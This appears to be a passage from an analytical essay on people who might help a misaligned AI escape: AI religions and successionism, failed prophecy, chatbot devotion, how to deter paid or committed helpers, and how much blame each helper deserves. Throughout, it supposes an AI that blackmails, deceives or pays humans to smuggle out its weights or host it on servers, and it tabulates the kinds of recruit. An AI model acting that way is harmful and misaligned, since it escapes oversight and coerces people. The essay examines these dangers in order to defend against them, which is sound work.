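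A small group can try to make up for its size by courting powerful people. The sociologist Roy Wallis, whose work Dawson also reprints, observed this in groups that expect the world to be transformed soon and so don't have time to convert people one by one. The Unification Church tried to place members as advisers to American politicians. For an AI religion, a dozen believers with access to the right company's computer systems could matter more than 10,000 at a rally.

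### When prophecy fails

Several of the beliefs described so far include a prediction that a superintelligence will come. According to a popular theory, a failed prediction would make the believers more fervent. The theory comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

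Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. According to the three psychologists, believers who had avoided publicity now phoned the newspapers and began looking for converts. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. The believers couldn't undo the failure, so they eased the discomfort by persuading others that the group had been right.

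Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's papers, some newly unsealed, and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, had announced the prophecy in a magazine that September and promised a book of her teachings. Martin had clashed with the local police over her efforts with high school students.

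The psychologists also classified similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots, and the book treats this as part of the quiet period. When she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half on 18 December, the book uses it as an example of how hard the group was recruiting.

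Worse, the researchers had helped to cause what they described. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he belittled Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up only after this, and then wrote the message about the cancelled flood. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

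The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She taught new followers for decades. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, in which Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy or of the message that replaced it.

Researchers who looked for the effect in other groups mostly didn't find it. Kelly lists a Pentecostal group that didn't start recruiting after its predicted apocalypse didn't happen, a Baha'i group that shrank and lost enthusiasm, and two studies in which failed predictions hurt recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses.

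Some scholars of religion still think that groups usually survive failed prophecies. Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that believers rarely see a failure, because they reinterpret the prophecy as having come true spiritually. Kelly replies that the surviving groups are just easier to find and study. He says that of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

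Kelly probably goes too far when he says that every major claim in the book is false. Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in aliens and their messages, and Aaron Gulyas, a historian quoted by The Debrief, thinks their commitment to UFOs deepened. Melton's essay opens with a 1985 warning of fires and raging floods from Martin, whom the psychologists had called "Mrs. Keech", so she apparently still expected a flood after giving up the original date.

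The general claim that failed prophecy strengthens belief therefore has little support. After a failure, a movement seems more likely to lose members and energy, while its most committed people drop the specific prediction and keep the outlook behind it. The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one group, since psychologists have also studied it in laboratories. A commenter in a forum thread titled *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* thinks the best example of dissonance may be the psychologists who studied the group, because they responded to the failure of their own prediction by spreading the theory more energetically.

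Most AI prophecies are harder to disprove than Martin's because they have no date. Sutton doesn't say when succession will happen, and Way of the Future warned that it might take a very long time. A prophecy that a particular model would become conscious in a given month would be much easier to disprove.

### A god that answers each follower

Dorothy Martin's followers needed her to receive their messages, but someone devoted to a chatbot can ask it directly. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026), a scholar of religion, suggests that this could produce a new kind of religious authority. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the authority a leader has when followers believe he has exceptional qualities. Shipley borrows the term "generative charisma" for what happens when a chatbot adapts to one person, remembers what she told it and seems wiser with every answer. A chatbot can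 become a guru to individual users without gathering the crowd that a human guru does.

The recruiters Barker studied had to look after their guests around the clock, and there were only so many of them. A chatbot can give the same attention to millions of people at once, at any hour. It can easily provide the intensive contact on Lofland and Stark's list and, for some people, the close bond as well. Even a very low conversion rate could produce many converts. If 100 million people used a chatbot that encouraged devotion, and it kept only a thousandth of the share that the Moonies' workshops kept, it would still gain 4,000 devotees.

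People who become devoted to a chatbot might not form a movement, though. A Moonie recruit made friends with other Moonies, who would notice if she left, but a chatbot user may never meet another believer. The system also adapts its answers to each user, so two users might end up with very different beliefs. Iannaccone's free riders wouldn't weaken this sort of devotion, because there is nothing shared for them to exploit, but a user who loses interest also has no congregation to keep her involved. The campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests that people with private attachments can come together when they all face the same loss, though a shared grievance united those users more than shared beliefs did.

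A chatbot might also change how a movement handles doubt. On the night the saucers didn't come, the group's mood recovered when a man they revered said that his own doubts had gone. He was reassuring one roomful of people, whereas a chatbot could reassure every doubter separately, with an explanation fitted to whatever bothered her. But a user can also ask a second chatbot whether the first one is talking nonsense, and the company that runs a chatbot can change its answers overnight, which no outsider could do to the messages Martin attributed to aliens.

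There is very little evidence on any of this. Shipley cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. He also mentions GitaGPT, an app whose avatars of the god Krishna give personal guidance based on the Bhagavad Gita. He accepts that most users don't see this as religious. Asking for advice after a break-up is very different from devotion, and the surveys can't show how many people become devoted.

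Researchers would learn more from a study like Barker's. They could recruit 1,000 people who had just started asking a chatbot about the meaning of life, and check after two years how many treated its answers as binding, how many had found fellow believers and how many had lost interest. AI companies' records would make this fairly easy, if their users agreed.

### Why successionism spreads

Successionism has spread without workshops or a church. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain how. Memetics treats ideas somewhat like genes. Some spread better than others, and an idea can spread well without being true. Kulveit therefore asks what makes successionism attractive, and mostly sets aside whether it is right.

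Kulveit starts with people who build AI. Most of them know the argument that very powerful systems could escape human control, yet they keep building them. They also want to think of themselves as good. The conflict between these thoughts is painful, so people are drawn to ideas that remove it. If AI is humanity's worthy heir, then the engineers are heroes on the right side of history, and the future will be good. Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort, including sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, and the long habit of assuming that progress is good for people.

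Successionism combines ideas that were already in circulation. Kulveit lists contempt for human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the comparison of AIs with children, and the belief that history has a direction. He thinks chatbots now also spread successionism. Where moderation is light, the personas that spread best are those that get people to protect them, often by claiming to be conscious, and such claims support the successionist case.

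Kulveit's account relies on cognitive dissonance, but Kelly's findings don't weaken it much. The account depends only on the modest claim that people prefer ideas that make them comfortable, which most of us can confirm from everyday experience.

The comments under the essay contain better objections. One reader thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and wished Kulveit had discussed the spread of ideas separately from successionism. Kulveit does give some counter-arguments, such as that most people want their children to inherit the future, but only in an appendix, after describing successionists as soothing themselves. Even if successionists do hold their view because it comforts them, it could still be right.

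The same reader said one could write a very similar essay about AI safety. It is also flattering to believe that the world is in danger and that you are one of the few people who can save it, and the belief gives people friends, jobs and a sense of purpose. Thelot (2026) does something like this in *The AI Apocalypse*. He compares warnings about superintelligence with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world, finds the same stages of tribulation, rescue and utopia in both, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But the resemblance doesn't show whether the warnings are true, which has to be checked directly, just as one would inspect a dam after an engineer warned that it would burst.

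Kulveit replied that he has overlapping concerns about the spread of doom and notes for an essay on it. He said that readers get lost when he explains such ideas without an example, but granted that he could have used several examples. This reasonably answers the charge of bias, but it makes the account less informative. If the same mechanism can spread both successionism and the fear of it, we can't use it to predict which one a worried engineer will adopt. Kulveit himself mentions more popular ways for the engineer to feel better, such as thinking that the risk is small or that it's best if the good guys get there first.

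Another commenter doubted that successionists feel any tension. He thought most of them had never seriously considered the downside because they assume that technology turns out well. Researchers could test who is right. If Kulveit is, engineers who take the danger seriously and keep building should become more sympathetic to succession over time, and more so than colleagues who think the danger is remote. Researchers would have to question both groups before they joined an AI company and again a few years later, since a company might also attract people who were already successionists.

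## Why conviction is harder to deter than greed

Most people who like the idea of AI succeeding humanity will never do anything to help an AI. To deter the few who might, a developer or government has to know what would put them off. The obvious method is to threaten punishment, which works best on people who help for money.

### How a paid helper decides

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that criminals weigh costs and benefits much as other people do. In the simplest version of his model, a person commits a crime if

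R > p × F

Here R is the reward, p is the chance that the police catch him, and F is the penalty, measured as the sum he would pay to avoid it.

Suppose an AI offers the courier from the server example a bigger job, carrying a hard drive out of a laboratory for 50,000 dollars, and he would pay 300,000 dollars to stay out of prison. If he has a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 30,000 dollars, so he takes the job and expects to come out 20,000 dollars ahead. If the laboratory searches more bags and the chance rises to 20%, the expected penalty is 60,000 dollars and he refuses, as he would at any chance above one in six.

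The laboratory could instead keep its searches as they are and hope that courts impose harsher penalties, but at a 10% chance of capture, the penalty would have to be as bad for the paid helper as losing more than 500,000 dollars. If more searches raise the chance to 20%, the AI only has to raise its offer above 60,000 dollars. Deterrence therefore raises the price of a paid helper, which an AI with plenty of money might still pay.

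The programmer, who opened his account for nothing, needs two more terms. Let V be what the AI's freedom is worth to him and q the chance that his help will achieve it. He acts if

q × V + R > p × F

If he would give up a million dollars to see the AI free and thinks he has an even chance of freeing it, the attempt is worth 500,000 dollars to him even if nobody pays him. A prison term that he counts as a 300,000 dollar loss would not deter him even if he were certain to serve it. But if better security cut his chance of success to 5%, the attempt would be worth only 50,000 dollars to him, and a 20% risk of prison, an expected loss of 60,000 dollars, would be enough to deter him.

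That treats conviction as a very strong preference, but someone who holds a sacred value refuses to trade it for money or other material goods. A nurse who would never sell a patient's records thinks selling them is wrong, and a larger offer would only insult her. If the programmer feels that way about the AI's freedom, nobody can assign a number to V. He may also care little about q, since people sometimes think they must try even when they expect to fail.

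### Offering money for a sacred value

Psychologists have disagreed about whether people will ever trade such values away. In laboratory experiments, mostly with American students, people reacted angrily when researchers asked them to exchange a sacred value for a reward, but they could often find a way to compromise. The students had little at stake, however. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied people with a great deal to lose: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

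All of them opposed compromise on these issues. The researchers called people moral absolutists if they rejected compromise no matter how much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. Roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists about that right.

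Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. One of the settlers' deals looked like this:

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| With a material reward | The same, and the United States pays Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

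As Becker would expect, the reward made people who were not absolutists less hostile to the deal, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. This pattern appeared among settlers, refugees and students.

A concession from the other side had the opposite effect. It roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and it cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter of what they had been. The concession didn't make people more confident that the deal would bring peace, so the gesture itself seems to have mattered.

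The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence rather than violence itself. Still, the samples were large, the participants were people in a real dispute, and other work is consistent with the results. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found that support for violence depended more on a sense of justice than on whether violence would improve anyone's situation.

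If some people hold an AI's survival sacred, a company could make things worse by offering them money to accept the AI's deletion. A user who regards her chatbot as a friend might be insulted by a free subscription to its successor. A symbolic concession, such as an apology, could do more good. The eulogy that OpenAI had GPT-4o write for itself was roughly the opposite of such a concession.

But more than half of the settlers did not treat the land as something they could never trade, even though the dispute is one of the most bitter in the world. I expect a smaller share of absolutists among people who sympathise with AI systems, since few of them have built their lives around the cause.

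### Fighters who put a cause before their families

People who get angry at a survey question may not be willing to take a risk. *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez, Atran and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 56 men on the front line in northern Iraq who had already risked their lives fighting the Islamic State (ISIS) at the village of Kudilah. They were 19 Kurdish Peshmerga, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen, and more than half had been wounded in battle.

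The researchers call someone a devoted actor if he holds a sacred value and is also "fused" with a group that shares it. To measure fusion, they showed each participant pictures of two circles, one for himself and one for the group, with different amounts of overlap. They counted him as fused only if he chose the picture with his circle entirely inside the group's.

All the fighters were devoted actors, and the researchers asked them to choose between their values and their groups. Of the 56 fighters, 59% put at least one value ahead of their family. These men were also willing to do more for the value than the other fighters were, on a list that included dying, carrying out a suicide attack, and torturing women and children. In a similar study in Spain, more than 77% of participants chose their family, but the minority who chose the value were also more willing to make sacrifices for it.

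The fighters also rated the strength of their own side and of ISIS by adjusting the size of two bodies on a screen, once for physical strength (men and weapons) and once for "spiritual" strength (conviction). Men who saw their own side as stronger in conviction were willing to sacrifice more, but differences in physical strength didn't reliably predict willingness to sacrifice. If that carries over to AI, telling a believer how many security staff a company employs might not discourage him much.

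The result is weaker than it may sound. In an online version with 311 Spaniards, the two kinds of strength together explained only 4% of the variation in people's answers. The front-line sample was small, and every man in it had already gone to war, so it can't show what makes someone go. Ginges and Atran, who worked on both projects, describe explaining this as perhaps the greatest challenge, because a sacred cause may spread through a population but move only a small part of it to violence.

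In another of the Spanish studies, with 816 participants, devoted actors were most willing to make sacrifices for democracy after a reminder of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. A threat to a cause seems to stir up the people who care about it most, so a developer who announced a deletion date for an AI could stir up its most devoted supporters. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review of this research, concludes that programmes aimed mainly at buying off or punishing extremists could well backfire, though it grants that calculation also plays a part in such conflicts.

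The programmer is not under fire alongside comrades. We don't know whether anyone can become fused with an AI, or with other people who love the same one. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by replacing the flag on the larger circle with a chatbot's name.

### What moved American spies

Spies are a closer comparison than soldiers because, like an employee who smuggles out a model, they usually abuse an institution's trust to help an outsider, and they work in secret. Intelligence officers sum up spies' motives as MICE, for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the scheme to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

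Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, counted the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. She worked for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre. The table gives each person's only or main motive, grouped by when the spying began.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
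| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Over the whole period, money was the main motive for 49% of the spies and divided loyalties for 25%. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. This includes an emigrant's affection for his native country as well as ideologies such as communism, so fewer than 25% must have spied for an idea.

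In Herbig's count, conviction and money were almost equally common motives after 1990. An earlier PERSEREC report had found a bigger change, with 17 of the 37 spies it counted since 1990 acting mainly from ideology or allegiance and only 10 for money, according to The Washington Times (2008). The difference may be partly because Herbig's later count includes more kinds of offence, such as leaks and illegal exports.

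Prison sentences became shorter as divided loyalties became more common, so the rise isn't proof that punishment deters the greedy but not the believers. In the first group, 12% received between one and five years, compared with 42% in the last. Herbig suggests other causes for the rise, including easier travel and communication and more employees with foreign ties. Her database also can't show how many people the threat of prison deterred, because it contains only those who went ahead despite the threat and were found out.

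Spies who acted from conviction could work for a long time without pay. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department official, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades and took no money. Ana Montes, another of Cuba's spies, told the court that she "felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself". Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an American arsenal, let an Israeli official photograph about 150 classified documents, also without pay. He said he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. A person who helped an AI might easily say they had thought they were doing so without harming humanity.

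Paid spies were often bad at weighing the reward against the risk. During the 1980s, when money was the main motive for nearly two in three spies, the authorities intercepted 39% of spies before they had passed on anything. Only four people in the database became millionaires from spying. One of them, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, later said he had wanted the money as proof that he "was not a failure". Someone in that state of mind may not pay much attention to whether his chance of capture is 10% or 20%.

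### Ways to deter a believer

Deterring committed people is still possible. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) argues that states can deter many terrorist groups from cooperating with the most dangerous ones, such as al-Qaida. It answers three common objections: that terrorists are irrational, that they don't fear death, and that they have no address at which to retaliate. The last objection would apply less to the programmer, who has a home and a job, though it might apply to the AI he helped.

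Trager and Zagorcheva's main proposal is to threaten what committed people value, rather than their lives or liberty. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines, wanted political concessions. The American and Philippine governments granted some and made clear that the group would lose them if it worked with al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that such a threat must come with a believable offer, and that both sides must prefer the bargain to a fight.

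A developer could try something similar by promising to store a retired model and review its treatment, on condition that nobody tries to smuggle it out. Someone who mainly wants to protect the AI would have a good reason to accept, but someone who wants humanity gone would not, because his aims don't overlap with the developer's. Threatening to delete the model if anyone breaks the condition could provoke the people the threat was meant to restrain, and if the AI has moral status, deletion would punish it for what a human did. Scattered chatbot users, unlike the Moro front's members, also have no leaders who could hold them to a bargain.

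Trager and Zagorcheva also discuss deterrence by denial, which means making an attack so hard that it no longer seems worth trying. This corresponds to q in the programmer's formula. A devoted actor might ignore poor odds and try anyway, but the security that failed to deter him could still stop him. Punishment offers no such backup, because imprisoning the programmer won't bring back an AI that has already escaped.

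Committed people also depend on others who care less. *Religion, terrorism and public goods* (Berman and Laitin, 2008) found that the main obstacle to suicide attacks is the danger that somebody else in the operation will defect, not a shortage of volunteers. If ten people know about a plan and each has a 5% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is about 40%.

Berman and Laitin doubt that belief explains why some groups overcome the problem of defection. Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have very similar ideas about holy war, but the first two, which also run schools and welfare services, have been deadlier. Berman and Laitin argue that these groups weed out likely defectors by demanding sacrifices, as other strict groups do, and give the remaining members services they would hate to lose. No AI movement is known to do anything comparable. But an AI might need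 far fewer people than a bombing does, and it could keep them from learning about each other.

*Religious Extremism* (Iannaccone and Berman, 2006) still recommends punishing violence more heavily, while also encouraging religious competition, better social services and private enterprise.

Believers sometimes give themselves away, too. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on an American destroyer, ordered videos by email from a jihadist website in London and praised its cause. When police later raided the home of the site's founder, they found a disk with the planned route of Abujihaad's battle group, and his emails became part of the evidence against him. Michael Druggan's posts while he worked at xAI suggest that an employee who believes AI should take over may also want to persuade his colleagues. But the Myerses kept quiet for thirty years, and people who argue openly may be the least likely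 to act in secret.

Unlike the Myerses' support, the programmer's rests on a belief about one AI's character, and the AI's developer may have records that prove him wrong. If the AI told him that it only wanted a safe place to exist while it was blackmailing the teacher, seeing the blackmail messages might quickly end his support. He would have to trust the records, and he already distrusts the developer, so they should come from someone else. Some believers would still excuse the lie or decide that the messages were fake. And if he holds the freedom of AIs in general sacred, one dishonest AI needn't change his mind, just as a campaigner for prisoners' rights can still believe in the cause after meeting a dishonest prisoner.

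### The four kinds of helper compared

Each kind of helper has different advantages for the AI. In the table, "evidence" means at least one documented case or study supports the entry, and "inference" means the entry only seems likely.

| | Unwitting | Coerced | Paid | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to recruit | A plausible story (evidence) | A secret or some other means of pressure (evidence) | A fee, often modest (evidence) | No fee (evidence), but perhaps a long search (inference) |
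| Reliability | Good until she learns the truth (inference) | Poor, because he wants a way out (inference) | Good until someone offers him a better deal (evidence) | Can last for decades (evidence), unless he loses faith (inference) |
| Secrecy | Poor, because she sees nothing to hide (inference) | Good while he fears exposure (inference) | Good, for his own protection (inference) | Anything from open enthusiasm to thirty years of silence (evidence) |
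| Initiative | Little beyond the task (inference) | As little as possible (inference) | Some offer their services (evidence) | Some look for ways to help (evidence) |
| Response to threats | The truth works better than a threat (inference) | An offer of protection works better than a second threat (inference) | Weighs the threat against the fee (inference) | May become more determined (evidence, from attitudes only) |

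Only the unwitting column has a case that involves an AI, in which an agent posed as several programmers during the AISI exercise. The other evidence comes from people who helped or fought for other people, and some of it is thin. The entry on a paid helper's reliability relies on Tai Shen Kuo, who spied for China mainly for money. After his arrest, he helped prosecute James Fondren, one of his own sources, and a judge cut his sentence from more than fifteen years to five.

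A real spy can also fit more than one column. Kuo paid a Pentagon analyst, Gregg Bergersen, who believed his information was going to Taiwan, so Bergersen was both paid and unwitting. An AI could use the same deception by posing as a foreign company that pays consultants.

Coercion may be more useful to an AI than it was to the KGB. Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 spies Herbig studied, and all five began before 1980. Herbig explains that foreign services used to threaten people's relatives in Eastern Europe or threaten to reveal that someone was gay, and that both methods largely stopped working. An AI that reads thousands of people's emails could find new secrets to use against them. Its victims would still want to escape, and a company can help them by promising not to sack anyone who reports a threat.

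A misaligned AI would probably use unwitting helpers for small jobs because they are cheap and plentiful. A committed helper would be worth finding for a job that takes months, needs judgement, and leaves the person alone with chances to back out. A paid helper could do that job too, but the AI would have to keep outbidding everyone else.

The studies of fighters may mislead here because they concern people prepared to die. Opening a server account takes ten minutes and feels much less dangerous, so somebody with only a mild belief in an AI's rights might do it. More people could therefore help than those studies suggest. But a clear law and a fair chance of getting caught could deter many of these people, because their belief is mild. The threat of punishment is probably least useful against the rare employee who has both strong convictions and access to the model.

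Requiring two people to approve any copying of a model still helps against an employee acting from conviction. If one employee in 500 would knowingly help an AI to escape, the chance that two chosen at random both would is one in 250,000. Believers may well be friends, so the company should choose the second person itself. Even then, an AI that had deceived one approver could try the same story on the other, so at least one of them should check the request in a way the AI can't interfere with, such as walking over to a colleague's desk.

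## How blame differs between the convinced, the deceived and the coerced

The four accounts in the server example are equally useful to the AI, but most people would be angrier with the courier, who took 3,000 dollars, than with the bookkeeper, who thought she was working for a small software firm. It is harder to say how angry they should be with the programmer. Unlike the bookkeeper, he helped the AI on purpose, but he did it because he thought it was right.

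Someone can act wrongly without deserving blame. Gideon Rosen's *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) gives the example of a kleptomaniac who steals a candy bar. She acts wrongly, but our indignation may fade when we learn that a disorder weakens her control over her actions. Even if the AI is misaligned and all four people did wrong by helping it, they could deserve very different amounts of blame. A company could also have good reason to lock out someone who deserved none.

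### What blame usually requires

People usually blame someone fully if he knew what he was doing and that it was wrong, could think it over and act on his conclusion, and nobody forced him. Philosophers influenced by P. F. Strawson add that blame responds to the attitude an act expresses. You would resent someone for treading on your hand out of contempt but not by accident, even if it hurt just as much.

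Whether the bookkeeper's ignorance excuses her depends on how careful she was. Rosen imagines a walker, Ed, who strays onto private land. Ed is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and there were none, even though he could have looked up the boundary at the municipal office. We owe other people ordinary prudence, not every possible precaution. So the bookkeeper didn't have to investigate an ordinary-looking client, but she should have asked questions if the client had wanted her to hide who was paying.

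The teacher knew what the server was for, but he had no fair opportunity to refuse, because his private photographs would have been sent to his school if he had. A threat excuses more when it is grave and the resulting harm is small. In English law, for example, duress is a defence to most crimes but not to murder. The teacher has a decent excuse if he expected the AI to run on the server without harming anyone, but a very poor one if he knew it meant to kill people. His excuse is also weaker if he could safely have gone to the police.

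Neither deception nor coercion excuses the courier. The same seems true of the programmer, who understood the request, was free to refuse it and paid the bill himself. His only possible excuse is that he did not believe he was doing wrong.

### Rosen's argument that moral ignorance excuses

Rosen thinks that this missing belief can be a full excuse. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) he defends the principle that a person who acts from ignorance is culpable only if he is culpable for the ignorance, and he applies it to ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of facts. Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, sets out the version he published in 2004. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

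1. Anyone who acts wrongly either believes at the time that he should act differently, or is ignorant that he should.
2. If he is ignorant, he is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
3. He is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from a blameworthy failure to take proper care over his beliefs, for example by not asking a question or not stopping to think.
4. That failure was also wrong, so premise 1 applies to it. Either he believed he should be taking more care, or he was ignorant of that too, and we have to look further back.
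5. So all blame goes back to some moment when a person did what he believed he shouldn't.

Philosophers call acting against your own judgement akrasia. Rosen illustrates the search for such an act with a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient with type B because she forgot to double-check the chart. She didn't know the blood was wrong, so we ask whether she is to blame for forgetting. She didn't realise she was forgetting, so we then ask whether she should have arranged a reminder. If nobody could have foreseen the lapse, she is blameless, even though her order could kill the patient.

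The moral version is more surprising. Rosen describes a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery. The lord may have been as reflective as anyone could reasonably expect, and only a moral genius would have seen that slavery was wrong. Rosen also imagines an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college fees but not his daughters', because everyone he respects does the same. Rosen thinks both men acted wrongly but neither deserves blame.

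Nobody had offered the lord an argument against slavery, but the programmer could find arguments against freeing an AI within minutes. That difference doesn't undermine Rosen's argument, because he asks only that people take reasonable care over their beliefs. If the programmer read the best arguments on both sides and still got it wrong, he has done what Rosen requires. On this view, a lazy believer would deserve more blame than a careful one, even if the careful one came to believe something much worse.

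### Replies to Rosen

Harman collects several objections, including Alexander Guerrero's point that uncertainty alone is no excuse. If Alice spoons a white powder into Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and he dies, she is plainly to blame even though she didn't know she was poisoning him. Rosen later agreed. Many people who help an AI would probably be as unsure about right and wrong as Alice is about the powder. If the programmer thought there was a fair chance that he was doing something terrible, his uncertainty doesn't excuse him.

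Another objection concerns people who don't want to know. Michele Moody-Adams points out that whole groups have failed to see the wrong in practices that benefited them. A user who longs to keep her chatbot may likewise avoid reading the reports about it without admitting this to herself. Premise 4 would excuse her because she never noticed she was being careless, but that seems to be a fault in the premise.

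William FitzPatrick replied to Rosen in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*. As Harman recounts it, the paper discusses Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who has persuaded himself that closing a firm and costing many people their jobs is merely aggressive. FitzPatrick thinks Potter must have been arrogant, lazy or dogmatic to believe this, and that we can blame him for it even if he never noticed those vices. Harman agrees that such vices can be blameworthy but doubts that they explain every case. Moral questions are hard, and many people in business have thought seriously about its ethics, discussed it with their critics and still reached the wrong view.

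Harman therefore needs a reply that works against a careful believer, and she bases it on what the believer knows. If Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, fully believing that it is sugar, nothing she knows could make her blameworthy. The slaveholder, however, knows that he is enslaving people, and in Harman's view that is enough to make him blameworthy even though he doesn't know it is wrong. Rosen extends excuses like Anne's to moral ignorance, whereas Harman thinks Anne's case shows only that ignorance of the facts excuses.

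Nomy Arpaly offers one explanation of this. On her account, as Harman presents it, an act is blameworthy if it comes from caring too little about what in fact matters morally, such as other people's suffering. Caring about morality in the abstract doesn't make up for that. A gangster who sincerely tries to do his duty, and thinks his duty is to the gang, cares a great deal about doing right but far too little about the shopkeeper he shoots. Harman extends this to beliefs. Thinking that the shopkeeper's life counts for nothing is itself a way of not caring about him, so the gangster is to blame for the belief as well as the shooting, however carefully he reached it.

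She accepts that, on her view, someone whose upbringing and evidence really did justify a false moral belief would still be blameworthy for holding it and acting on it. She calls this a kind of moral bad luck. Rosen would call it unfair, and that objection is reasonable in the case of the Sumerian lord. She also says that she hasn't argued for her view independently of the cases, so she gives readers who don't already blame the careful gangster little reason to do so.

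Most readers probably do blame him, but a compromise seems possible in which an excuse reduces blame without removing it. Growing up where nobody questioned slavery seems to excuse a person a good deal, but he seems much less excused if he has heard the objections and found them unconvincing, and hardly at all if he also knows that people will die.

### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) gives good reasons to be careful about treating sincerity as a virtue. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Everyone has taught Huck that this is theft, so his conscience tells him to turn Jim in. He sets out to do it, but Jim calls Huck his only friend, and when two slave-hunters ask about the man on the raft, Huck lies. He thinks he has been weak and wicked. Bennett describes this as sympathy defeating a bad morality.

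Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, told his generals that the glory of the SS lay in carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". Bennett thinks Himmler had a real, if wicked, morality and obeyed it despite the strain. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor took as signs of a divided mind.

Sincerity doesn't seem to excuse people. Few would accept that Himmler, because he was sincere, had a better excuse than a camp guard who did the same work for his wages and knew it was murder. Himmler's sincerity seems to have made things worse, because it gave him a reason to override the pity that might have stopped him.

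Huck's case also supports Arpaly. Huck believed he was doing wrong by protecting Jim, so if he deserves credit, it is because he cared about Jim. And if people can deserve credit for doing what they believe is wrong, it would be odd if they could never deserve blame for doing what they believe is right. James Montmarquet argues that Huck's act isn't praiseworthy because Huck didn't believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck's praiseworthiness against this objection.

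Bennett advises us to test our principles against our sympathies and revise the principles when the conflict becomes intolerable. This works badly for the programmer. He has been talking to the AI, which can tell him that he is its only friend, just as Jim told Huck. The people his help might hurt are strangers who don't know that he exists. His sympathy would pull him toward the AI whether or not the AI deserved it. But Bennett doesn't want us to obey sympathy blindly. In his example, a mother should hand her sick child to the doctor even though the child screams when she tries.

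### Is conviction better or worse than pay?

Suppose the courier and the programmer both know that the AI might hurt people. The courier decides that $3,000 matters more than this risk, while the programmer decides that the AI's freedom does. If AI systems can matter morally, the programmer has at least weighed the risk against something important, and on Arpaly's account that makes him less blameworthy than the courier.

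But if he helped because he despises people and wants them gone, he would be worse than the courier, who has nothing against anyone and acted only for the fee. Whether conviction makes an act better or worse therefore depends mostly on what the person is convinced of. He may also be harder to deter, which is a reason to watch him more closely but doesn't add to his guilt.

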